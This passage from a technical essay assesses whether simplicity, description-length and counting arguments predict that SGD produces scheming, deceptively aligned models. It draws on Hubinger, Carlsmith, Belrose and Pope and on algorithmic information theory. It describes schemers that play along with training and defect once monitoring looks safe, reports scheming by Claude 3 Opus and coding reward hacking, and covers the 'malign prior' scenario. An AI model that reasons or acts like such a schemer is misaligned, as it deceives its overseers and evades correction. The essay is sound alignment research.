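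Carlsmith's use of percentages makes sense if SGD favours simple algorithms because they leave more parameters for other work. Fifty extra parameters in a trillion would make no noticeable difference to performance. To get odds of 10^15 to 1, a defender of the simplicity argument has to assume instead that SGD selects models in proportion to 2^(−L), that this holds down to differences of a few dozen bits in a trillion-parameter network, and that L includes the length of the pointer. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that SGD selects in proportion to simplicity, and Hubinger does not establish it at that precision in his talk.

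The comparison with speed has a similar gap. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If a schemer needs ten of them to decide to play along, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation, while its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. The ten steps don't include checking whether it is safe to defect, which could be much harder under close monitoring. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts the schemer more than the simpler goal helps it. But a percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters have no common unit, and he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". He grants that SGD might weight simplicity far more heavily, but sees no reason to think so.

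The two-part score from minimum description length does supply a common unit, since it measures both a model's complexity and its loss in bits. If a schemer's extra reasoning leaves less computation for the task, it should raise the loss slightly. Suppose the schemer's predictions are worse by a millionth of a bit per word. Its 50-bit advantage is gone after 50 million words, and developers train large language models on trillions. Anyone who applies the prior strictly enough for 50 bits to be decisive must also accept that tiny differences in performance are decisive.

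Those differences could also favour the schemer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a schemer can get a lower loss than an aligned model by exploiting flaws in the specification, for instance by deceiving the people who give feedback. Hubinger avoids the issue by assuming that all three models perform perfectly, but real training may well stop before their performance is exactly equal. Carlsmith suspects that both the simplicity advantage and the speed cost could be negligible compared with factors such as how early the developers stop training.

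He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the advantage may be very small. He gives more weight to the looser argument that there are many ways to be a schemer and we don't know which models SGD prefers. But he describes this as a move towards agnosticism.

### Maximising hydrogen

The simplicity argument also predicts which goal a schemer will have. Suppose that SGD selects very strongly for simple goals, that schemers benefit because their goals can be simpler, and that the route training takes doesn't matter. Then SGD should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith says that if this were "maximize hydrogen", we should expect a schemer with that goal even if its training was entirely about gold coins.

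Carlsmith doubts that schemers have simpler goals, and most stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training. A defender of the claim could reply that concepts that matter in training become easier to turn into goals. But the concepts that matter most in training include the designers' objective and the reward, so by the same reasoning, models that pursue either of those would also have simpler goals.

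There is a little evidence about schemers' goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) describes Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, as occasionally scheming, in some contexts for animal welfare and in others for long-run harmlessness. Neither looks like the shortest long-term goal available, and harmlessness is close to what the model's developers were training for. This is evidence from only one model, but it fits the hydrogen prediction badly.

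A very strong simplicity bias would also weaken a schemer's reason to scheme. If SGD keeps simplifying the model's goal after the model has begun to play along with training, a model whose goal could be simpler can expect to lose that goal even if it plays along. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that such a model might still play along, on the chance that it is the model the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith replied that a model shouldn't believe it has that chance if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

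He also notes that a common explanation for simplicity bias doesn't apply to goals. A network that prefers simple patterns may predict well because the patterns in the world are often simple. But there is no true goal in the world that a simple goal would be more likely to match, so to favor simple goals, SGD would have to apply a preference that is useful for learning facts to goals as well.

### Whether the goal is a separate part

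Hubinger's calculation divides a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure and a goal. He called this division a convenient picture and expected real models to be a mess. But the calculation depends on it, because the first two terms cancel only if they are the same for a schemer and an aligned model.

One commenter on Hubinger's talk argued that the schemer's simplicity advantage disappears if the schemer and the aligned model have the same world model. To do well in training, a schemer needs a full specification of the training objective in its world model and some way to refer to it when planning. If the aligned model has the same world model, its goal can use the same reference and may be as short as the schemer's. If the aligned model's world model lacks the specification, the schemer's world model is longer.

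Hubinger answered that the simplest world model might contain little more than physics, and the commenter later accepted this. The model would infer everything else, including what its trainers want, each time it ran. An aligned model would then have no stored concept of the training objective for its goal to refer to, so it would have to specify the objective in full. A schemer would need only its simple goal and would infer the rest.

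Carlsmith's limit of 50 bits assumes a very different world model, one like GPT-4's, with many human concepts already stored in the weights. This is much closer to real networks. Working out the concept of honesty from physics would take vastly more computation than a network can do in one pass through its layers, so networks have to store results that a minimal program would recompute. The odds of 10^15 to 1 therefore rest on incompatible assumptions, because the 50 bits come from networks that store their concepts, while converting those bits to odds uses a prior that would favour recomputing them. Restricting the prior to networks of a fixed size removes the conflict, but it also builds the limit on computation into the inductive bias, so speed can no longer be set aside as a separate consideration.

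There is not much evidence for a separate goal slot either. Hubinger mentions that researchers who looked inside game-playing networks found a gold-coin detector connected to the choice of actions. That resembles a goal, but it is not a slot in which SGD could replace coins with any other concept the network knows. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a motivation can be as small as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use such motivations to describe what a model does, and explicitly avoid claiming that each one matches a part of the network. They cite a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cheats for reward when writing code but behaves well in conversation. If goals are scattered among context-dependent habits like these, no single number gives the length of "the goal".

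### Whether scheming needs more parameters

An audience member suggested to Hubinger that a schemer must be more complex because it needs both its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger replied that it needs more computation but not a longer description. A network's weights stay fixed across inputs, while its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. A schemer's conclusion about what its trainers want appears only in the activations, so the weights don't need to contain it.

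The argument that schemers have simpler goals works if the model already has a general planning procedure that can run for longer without getting any bigger. A Python program can do this because a loop can repeat the same line any number of times. In a standard feedforward network, each layer has its own weights, so a calculation that needs ten steps in a row needs ten sets of weights that can carry them out. Those weights may already exist for other purposes. If they don't, the schemer needs additional parameters, and Carlsmith's upper limits on its savings, 50 parameters or a million, don't leave room for many. A model that reasons in writing is more like the Python program, since it runs the same layers again for every word. Hubinger's calculation in a 2022 talk does not include this, and a later commenter thought the analysis needed updating for it.

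A schemer could avoid repeating the reasoning by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training. But Carlsmith points out that the stored conclusion also takes up parameters. Once this conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, SGD might keep it and remove the goal that led to it, and the model would no longer be a schemer.

### Later versions of the argument

Mallen and Shlegeris list simplicity as one of several influences on what training produces, alongside speed, the number of possible goals and the habits a model acquires by imitating text. They say earlier discussions usually measured the simplicity of the goal alone, rather than of all the weights involved in pursuing it. On their account, simplicity may favour a single general motivation over a patchwork of special-purpose ones. But wanting reward is as general a motivation as scheming, so this doesn't single out schemers.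 Simplicity may even turn schemers into reward-seekers, because a schemer needs circuitry for recognising when to stop pursuing reward. If that situation never arises in training, a network without the circuitry would be simpler and do just as well.

Two other papers drop the assumption that the rival models perform equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training can lead to a simpler, misaligned solution even if only aligned behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. *Patterning* (2026) cites a mathematical result by Elliott and colleagues that, in reinforcement learning, the Bayesian posterior can favour a simpler policy over a more complex one that earns more reward. Complexity here is a property of regions of parameter space, so nobody has to guess the length of a program.

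These papers strengthen the case that something simple may displace a complicated objective, but not the case that it would be a schemer in particular. *Patterning* gives the example of a reward model, a network that scores answers, learning to score longer answers higher. Such a shortcut is simple because it leaves out most of what the designers care about, so it loses some performance. Hubinger's schemer has to understand everything the designers care about and act on it throughout training, so it can't save bits this way.

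*How complex are myopic imitators* measures complexity by actual program length and works out what a strong preference for short programs would favour. Its author is "quite confident" that the assumptions don't hold for current deep learning systems, which seem to consist more of circuits and interpolation than of such programs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rates the path to deceptive alignment as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and where people deploy it.

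Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned". This does not refute his earlier argument, which was about models that fully understand a complicated training objective and perform perfectly on it.

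## What the theory of description length guarantees

Neither Christiano nor Hubinger specified a language for their description lengths. A well-known theorem limits how much the choice of language can change a length, but this limit is often larger than the differences in length that their arguments rely on.

### Changing the language

The invariance theorem is the result, mentioned earlier, that switching from one universal machine, U, to another, V, changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object x by at most a constant:

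|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The invariance theorem limits how much the length of an object's shortest program can differ between two universal machines, U and V. Any program for V will run on U if it is preceded by an interpreter, which is a program for U that imitates V. If the interpreter takes 800 bits, no object needs more than 800 extra bits on U compared with V. An interpreter in the other direction gives the corresponding limit for V. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies this to Lisp and Python, and also gives an exception, a universal machine that accepts programs only as rows of 1s, which makes them exponentially longer.

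The theorem makes the choice of machine unimportant for long objects. If c is 5,000 bits, the description lengths that two machines give a trillion-bit string differ by at most one 200-millionth of the string's length. But a bit-counting argument depends on the difference between two description lengths, and that difference may stay small however large the network is. If the two interpreters take i and j bits, changing machines can lengthen one hypothesis by up to i bits and shorten its rival by up to j, so the gap can change by up to i + j bits. Christiano's 9,000-bit gap is certain to keep its sign only if the two interpreters together take fewer than 9,000 bits.

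Some interpreters are small enough for the guarantee to be useful. John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a minimal programming language whose interpreter, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions, takes 829 bits in a version of Tromp's language that reads bytes. Tromp leaves the reverse, an interpreter for his language written in Brainfuck, as an exercise. To guarantee that a 9,000-bit gap keeps its sign, the two interpreters together must take less than 9,000 bits, which leaves about 1,020 characters for the one in Brainfuck, at eight bits a character. Interpreters for large languages such as Python would take far more bits.

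The constant is a worst case, and languages may agree much more closely in practice. A program that generates the prime numbers takes 167 bits in Tromp's language and 184 in Haskell, a full-sized language. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov's expectation that "reasonable" machines would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. If he was right, switching from one reasonable machine to another might erase Carlsmith's 50-bit gap but probably not the 9,000-bit gap.

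An unreasonable machine is easy to construct. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes one that works like an existing machine but has a very short abbreviation for one long program. Suppose a language is the same as Python except that the single bit 0 stands for Christiano's translator head and every other program starts with a 1. The translator head now takes one bit and the simulator head takes 1,001. The theorem still holds, with a constant of roughly 10,000 bits, because an interpreter for this language written in Python has to contain the translator head. The example is contrived, but a network trained on a lot of human text may also have short ways of expressing human concepts that take many lines of Python.

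Carlsmith suspects that discussions of simplicity often assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that the various measures all track it imperfectly. He grants that different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume simplicity realism, and he finds it unclear when the constants matter.

### From programs to weights

The theorem guarantees even less when one of the two languages is a neural network. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) states a version that covers any interpreter, universal or not, but holds in only one direction. We can treat a network's architecture as an interpreter whose programs are settings of the weights. A short Python script can run the network, so every function the network can compute has a Python program only slightly longer than the list of weights.

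There is no such limit in the other direction. A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers and needs separate weights for each step of a loop, so the number of extra bits grows with the number of steps. A function that takes 1,000 bits of Python might take millions of bits of weights, or the architecture might be unable to compute it.

Two other results limit what anyone can do with estimated lengths. One concerns adding up the lengths of parts, as Christiano and Hubinger both do. Tromp gives a program that describes a pair of objects by combining a shortest program for the first with a description of the second given the first, so the pair takes at most 657 bits more than the sum of those two lengths. The sum can also exceed the length of the pair's shortest description, but by no more than a constant, which he doesn't calculate. An error of 657 bits is small next to 9,000 bits but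 much larger than 50. It may cancel when comparing two models with similar parts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The other is Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Writing down a short description of an object proves that one exists, but proving that no shorter one exists is much harder. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every formal system has a complexity limit that it can't prove any particular string exceeds, although nearly all strings do. On typical machines this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So even if the translator's shortest description is 10,000 bits long, proving it is probably impossible.

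### From short descriptions to high probabilities

Suppose a universal machine reads random bits, as in the coin-tossing picture. The shortest program for x comes up with probability 2^(−K(x)), so the probability P(x) that the machine outputs x is at least that high. It could be much higher if many longer programs also print x. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that these programs can't add more than a constant factor:

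2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

By the coding theorem, simple outputs of a universal machine must be probable and complex ones improbable, up to a factor of 2^c, where c is a constant. If c is ten, that factor is 1,024.

Most maps from inputs to outputs, including a network's parameter-function map, are not universal machines. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker theorem for them. Let P(x) be the fraction of a map's inputs that produce x. A short program that has the map f and the size n of its input space can try every input, record how often each output occurs, and give the common outputs short codewords. The codeword for x takes about −log₂ P(x) bits, so x can't be much more complex than that for someone who already has f and n:

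P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + c)

If the map itself has a short description, K(x | f, n) is close to K(x). Nobody can compute K(x) in general, so Dingle and colleagues estimate it with a compression algorithm. Writing K̃(x) for the estimate, they get:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. In their examples, a is 0.32 for the folding of short RNA molecules, 0.60 for a model of financial trading and 0.13 for a model of plant growth. Ten extra bits of estimated complexity lower the bound by a factor of about 9 when a is 0.32 and about 2.5 when a is 0.13, whereas under a simplicity prior the same ten bits would lower the probability by a factor of 1,024. Before converting bits measured with a compressor into odds at the usual rate of a factor of two per bit, one therefore has to find a for the map in question.

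The larger difference from Levin's theorem is the lack of a lower bound, so a simple output can be very improbable, even though a complex one can't be very probable. Suppose Christiano's figures were the complexities of two whole functions, with a = 1 and b = 0. The simulator's probability could then be anything up to 2^(−1,000), and the translator's anything up to 2^(−10,000). The actual values could be 2^(−12,000) for the simulator and 2^(−10,000) for the translator, which would make the translator far more probable despite its greater complexity. Looking only at functions that fit the training data doesn't help, because that leaves the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged.

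*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that simple outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and few inputs are simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds that the bound doesn't require a map to be biased, since a map that gives every output the same probability also satisfies it.

The bound still helps predict what a random draw will produce. In the RNA example, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the possible structures account for more than half of the inputs, and most inputs lead to structures fairly close to the bound. Dingle and colleagues also use complexity to predict which of two outputs is more probable, which works if both lie near the bound. But the human simulator and the direct translator were chosen by description, not drawn at random, so neither is guaranteed to lie near the bound. Even if each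 simple output is more probable than each complex one, the complex outputs may be more probable as a group because there are so many of them.

### Whether the bound is trivial

Carlsmith worries that this kind of result may be empty. If a function takes up a large share of parameter space, anyone who knows the distribution over parameters can give it a short codeword. This is the same circularity as in his murderer example, and it would arise for any distribution. He sees a similar problem with the claim that shorter programs must get more probability. Any distribution over infinitely many programs has to give most long programs very little probability, since the probabilities must sum to 1.

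The objection is right about the first inequality, which uses K(x | f, n). That inequality holds for every map because the code uses the map's own probabilities. Dropping f and n from the formula adds content because complexity then no longer depends on the map. Dingle and colleagues measure complexity by counting the distinct patterns in an output string, without looking at how often the map produces that string. They could therefore have failed to find a preference for strings with few patterns.

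Dingle and colleagues found no preference for simple outputs in one of their examples. They filled a 32-by-32 grid with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and turned each result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign, much as a simple neural network would. Some outputs were far more common than others, but their frequency was unrelated to their complexity. Describing the grid takes 1,024 bits and an output takes at most 32, so the details of the grid determined which outputs were common. When they instead built the grid by repeatedly shifting one very simple row, they did find a preference for simple outputs.

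A newly initialised network can meet the condition that the map be simple, since its architecture and the distribution of its starting weights usually have short descriptions. But when an already trained network is trained further, its existing weights become part of the map, so the bound applies to a function's complexity given those weights. This conditional complexity is closer to Hubinger's L(f | W) than to the length of a Python program, and it is harder to measure independently because an ordinary compressor has no access to what the weights encode.

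Carlsmith finds the results that use independent measures of complexity more substantive. The most relevant of these come from drawing network weights at random and recording which functions appear. In all these results, P(x) is a probability under random sampling, not under SGD.

### What a short code promises

MDL has a guarantee of its own, and it concerns prediction. Suppose a forecaster starts with a simplicity prior over a list of hypotheses, predicts each new item with a weighted average of their predictions, and updates the weights by Bayes's rule. If the forecaster's loss on each item is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happens, then for every hypothesis H on the list,

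total loss ≤ L(H) + L(D|H)

Suppose a forecaster averages the predictions of a list of models, giving each model H a starting weight of 2^(−L(H)), where L(H) is the length of H's description in bits. The forecaster then does at most L(H) bits worse than H over the whole dataset, however long the dataset is. For example, if a translator on the list takes 10,000 bits to describe, the forecaster does at most 10,000 bits worse than the translator. As with codes for strings, the forecaster must fix the weights before seeing the data.

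The minimum description length (MDL) principle doesn't require simple hypotheses to be true. Grünwald calls MDL a strategy for learning from data, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Suppose the data follow an exponential curve plus noise, and we use MDL to fit polynomials. No polynomial is correct, but MDL picks a simple one when there are few data points and more complex ones as the data accumulate, so the fit gets steadily closer to the curve.

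The guarantee applies only to a forecaster who follows the rule, and SGD might not. It also covers only the data the forecaster predicts, so low loss on the training labels doesn't show whether a learner has found the translator or the simulator.

### Codes designed to avoid arbitrary lengths

The researchers who developed MDL knew that invented code lengths were a problem. Early users often encoded hypotheses with codes that seemed "intuitively reasonable". Grünwald considers this unsatisfactory because the same hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, so the method risks becoming arbitrary. Jorma Rissanen, the main originator of MDL, first looked for the code with the best worst-case performance, and later replaced two-part codes with codes that don't describe individual hypotheses at all.

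Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, treat one of these, normalised maximum likelihood, as perhaps the most fundamental. A code's regret on some data is the number of bits it uses beyond what the best-fitting hypothesis would have used. Normalised maximum likelihood makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be. For each possible dataset, it takes the probability given by whichever hypothesis fits that dataset best, then divides by the sum S of these probabilities over all datasets:

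P(D) = P(D | best-fitting H) / S

For two tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the best-fitting bias gives a probability of 1 to two heads, 1 to two tails and 1/4 to each mixed sequence. These sum to S = 2.5, and dividing by S gives the code's probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The regret is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits, on every sequence. For the 10,000-digit string with one-fifth 1s, the regret is about 7 bits, half of the 14 that the two-part code used to state the number of 1s.

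The regret measures the complexity of the whole family of hypotheses, which depends on more than the number of parameters. Grünwald describes two laws from psychology, Stevens' and Fechner's, that relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it seems. Each has two adjustable parameters. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted them better than Fechner's did 67 per cent of the time, because it can fit more patterns. So counting parameters, as Carlsmith does when he allows one parameter per bit, also measures complexity only roughly.

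In its basic form, this code treats every hypothesis in the family alike. If the translator and the simulator are two settings of the same network and fit the labels equally well, the code gives no reason to prefer either. It also fails to compress the labels if the network is flexible enough. If a network can perfectly fit any assignment of yes-or-no labels to n images, each labelling has a setting that gives it a probability of 1, so S is 2^n and the regret is n bits, as many as it takes to list the labels.

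For many families with infinitely many possible outcomes, S is infinite and the code doesn't exist, as *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026) also notes. Grünwald and Roos deal with this by adding a "luckiness function", which gives some hypotheses more weight than others. The function could also break the tie between the translator and the simulator, but someone would have to choose the weights, because minimising the worst case doesn't determine them.

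Lengths such as 1,000 and 10,000 bits are therefore the kind that Rissanen set out to eliminate. A defender can fairly reply that bit-counting arguments try to predict what SGD does, not recommend a method of inference. SGD may have a strong and lopsided bias, and a code that matched it would be the right one to use even if a statistician found it arbitrary. But the theory of good codes can't supply such a code, so finding it requires measuring what SGD does.

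### Short programs that take too long

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Levin proposed an alternative, Kt, that includes it:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of running time), over all programs that print x

Doubling the running time adds one bit. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior makes a similar trade-off with probabilities, giving about half the weight to a program that runs twice as long as another of the same length.

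Kt adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so it penalizes the slow compressed model that an ordinary simplicity prior could find in place of Christiano's two-stage repair. That model's search takes about 2^10,000 draws, which adds about 10,000 bits to its Kt and cancels the saving. The penalty is small for less extreme differences in speed. A program that runs a million times longer than its rival gets only 20 extra bits, which would hardly affect a 9,000-bit gap. A network, by contrast, has a fixed amount of computation that it can't exceed, however many bits that would save.

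With no limit on running time, the shortest program may be very strange. Solomonoff's prior averages the predictions of all programs, weighted by 2^(−length), and alignment researchers dispute whether it is "malign". The worry is that a short program could simulate simple laws of physics until intelligent beings evolve and work out that someone is using the program's output. They might then give correct predictions as part of a plan to gain influence outside the simulation. If this were the shortest program that fits some training data, a search for short programs would select a schemer. But the program also needs bits to specify where in the simulated universe to read the output, and whether it would still be shorter than a direct description is another guess about lengths. Carlsmith thinks this scenario differs in important ways from scheming in trained models, and doubts that arguments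 assuming unbounded computation should get much weight, if any. Kt, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length, might not rule the scenario out on its own. A simulation of 10^120 steps adds only about 400 bits to Kt, even though a real network couldn't run it.

Even a short program that runs quickly may be impossible to learn. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity and low Kt because the generator and seed are short and the generator is fast. But if the generator is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm without the seed, including one that trains a network, can predict the next digit noticeably better than chance.

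Finzi and colleagues define information relative to an observer with limited computation. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. This is the two-part MDL score restricted to time-limited programs. They call the length of the chosen program the data's "epiplexity", and the expected number of bits for the data its time-bounded entropy. A secure pseudorandom string has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy.

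With this definition, less computation can favour a longer program. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the networks behind most language models, to predict a row of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. One version predicted the state after many steps directly, while a looped version worked through the intermediate states. With little computation, the direct version gave the shorter total code, and its estimated program length grew as it apparently learned more about patterns that travel along the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the looped version gave the shorter total code and the estimated program length fell abruptly, probably because this version had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues consider this case uncommon, and expect that models trained on natural data usually learn more structure with more computation.

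The experiment also bears on the vault example, in which the predictor tracked every cell in the Game of Life and the translator had to store large patterns. Finzi and colleagues use the same game to illustrate the opposite case, in which a predictor doesn't have enough compute to update every cell and has to learn about the objects and how they move. Its internal variables would then be closer to human concepts, and the translator might be short. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life behaves this way, but their experiment with the simpler rule makes it plausible.

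Epiplexity limits how long the winning program can run but not how hard it is to find. In a footnote, Finzi and colleagues suggest comparing only models that a given optimisation procedure can reach with a given architecture. That would bring description length much closer to what SGD learns, but calculating this restricted description length would require knowing which models SGD can reach.

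## Counting functions, programs or parameters

Some arguments for expecting schemers depend on how many schemers are possible, rather than on how short any one of them is. Carlsmith's report gives two. The strict counting argument is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things equal, SGD should select a schemer. The hazy counting argument is only that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer with high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all.

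Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument, because SGD might favour non-schemers however few they are. He gives more weight to the hazy one, though he calls it "not especially principled". He also notes that people sometimes present the strict argument as part of an argument about simplicity, often without saying what they mean by simplicity or how SGD selects for it. The two arguments are connected, because picking out one of N equally probable models takes log₂ N bits, so a property that many models have takes fewer bits to specify than one that few have. This holds only if the models are equally probable, which depends on what we count as one model.

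### The overfitting parody

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) applies the strict argument to the question of whether SGD selects networks that overfit, which has a known answer. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on those examples. There are more ways to overfit, so by the strict argument SGD should select a network that overfits.

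In their example, a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 10,000², or 10^8, possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of those sums to each pair, so the number of functions is

19,999^(10^8) ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The training set has 992 problems. Requiring the right answer to all of them leaves 19,999^(10^8 − 992) functions, or about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

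Suppose we draw one of the remaining functions uniformly at random. It answers each unseen problem correctly with probability 1/19,999, so it should get about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems right. Belrose and Pope found that the proportion of functions that get more than half right is too small for standard high-precision software. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on these 992 problems generalise to new ones.

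The count fails because, when every function is equally probable, the answers to the training problems carry no information about any other answer. No learning procedure could then do better than guessing, so anyone who counts functions in this way has assumed that learning is impossible. Wider networks also usually generalise better, if the starting weights and learning rate are scaled to suit the width, whereas the count implies that they should generalise worse because they can compute more functions.

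Networks can overfit, so an inability to overfit does not explain why they generalise. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing scores 50. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5 per cent, even though many of the parameter settings that generalised badly were close to the one it found.

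The parody shows that the strict argument is invalid, because even if schemers outnumber other models, it doesn't follow that SGD will probably find one. The parody doesn't show that schemers are improbable.

### Equal probabilities for what

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They argue that the principle works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Even for dice, it fails if we apply it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

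They also mention Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability of a schemer similarly depends on which options we treat as equally likely. If we treat all goals as equally likely, a schemer is nearly certain. The probability is 1/3 if we instead use Hubinger's three kinds of model as the options, and 1/2 if the only options are that the model is a schemer or that it is not.

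The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed a restricted principle of indifference that applies only to whatever explains everything else. If a model's goal explained its behaviour, this might justify counting goals but not functions, and the parody would fail. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is just a summary of behaviour, and that networks trained as a whole are unlikely to have a separate slot for one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they became very modular. Even if networks do have a goal slot, that is no reason to think SGD fills it with every goal equally often.

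Belrose and Pope argue that replacing "more numerous" with "simpler" doesn't avoid the problem. If a language gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, "simple" just means "likely", as in Carlsmith's murderer example. If "simple" means something else, the claim that training favours simple models needs evidence about training. In their second parody, an overfitting network is simple because it can output a constant on everything outside the training set. This parody is weaker because, as Carlsmith replied, fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function doesn't seem simple.

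### Counting programs

Hubinger replied in the comments on the essay that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Suppose a program of n bits fits the data, and a rival needs 2n bits for its core logic and another m bits to specify its output on unseen inputs. Counting functions gives the rival 2^m versions and the short program only one. But if we write both as strings of 2n + m bits, the short program fixes only the first n, and the machine ignores the rest. So 2^(n+m) strings contain the short program, which is 2^n times as many as the 2^m that contain some version of the rival.

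Another commenter illustrated this with a one-megabyte (8-million-bit) Python file. Suppose a lookup table of the training data takes up half the file. The other half can contain anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such files. If a short program that captures the pattern takes 1,000 bits, the remaining 7,999,000 bits can be comments that Python ignores, which gives 2^7,999,000 files. Files with the short program therefore outnumber files with the lookup table by a factor of 2^3,999,000, although all the files with the short program compute the same function.

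The same method gives the right answer for addition. Each sum takes about 14.3 bits to write down, so a program that stores the 992 training answers needs about 14,200 bits for the answers alone. In Python, a function that adds two numbers takes 14 characters, or 112 bits.

Hubinger derives the simplicity prior from the universal machine described earlier, which reads bits set by fair coin flips. He is indifferent between the two values of each bit, and the preference for short programs follows from that.

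Belrose objected that no probability distribution can treat all infinite strings equally, and that a prior with an exponential preference for short programs isn't indifferent. Hubinger is right about the mathematics, because fair coin flips define a distribution over infinite strings. Each individual string has probability zero, and the strings that begin with any given L bits have total probability 2^(−L). But Belrose is right that the prior contains a substantive assumption. We could be indifferent between functions instead of tape bits, and of the two, only indifference between tape bits makes learning possible. Hubinger also has to choose a universal machine, and says he would look for one whose prior generalises about as well as machine learning does.

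### Adding up a class

Hubinger then applied the method to schemers, assuming, as in his 2022 talk, that only the goals differ in length. In his setup, the simplest aligned goal takes *a* bits, giving a model some long-term goal takes *l* bits, and specifying which goal takes *b* more. He usually argues that the simplest schemer has a shorter goal than the simplest aligned model, but here he supposed the opposite, that *a* is less than *l* + *b*. The count can still favor schemers if *l* is less than *a*, because any choice of the *b* bits gives a schemer.

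For example, let a = 100, l = 95 and b = 20. Every schemer then has a goal of 115 bits, and there are 2^20 of them, a little over a million. Under a simplicity prior their relative weights are:

One aligned model: 2^(−100)

One schemer: 2^(−115)

All schemers: 2^20 × 2^(−115) = 2^(−95)

The aligned model is 32,768 times as probable as any particular schemer, but schemers as a group are 32 times as probable as the aligned model. In general, N models of L bits each have the same total weight as a single model of L − log₂ N bits. A bit-counting argument about kinds of model therefore has to sum the weights of all the models of each kind. Comparing only the shortest model of each kind would favour the aligned model by 15 bits, while the sum favours the schemers by 5.

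Steven Byrnes made the same point in a later exchange about the essay, after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", but a program that contains only the shorter string and reads its goal from whatever comes next in memory will have an arbitrary goal. Byrnes regards counting the possible goals and measuring the length of the specification as two ways of describing the same calculation.

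If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The person he was answering had asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. The numbers above suggest that counting matters when a class has very many members of similar length. If there were also a schemer with a 94-bit goal, it alone would outweigh the million schemers at 115 bits, and the shortest description would determine the result.

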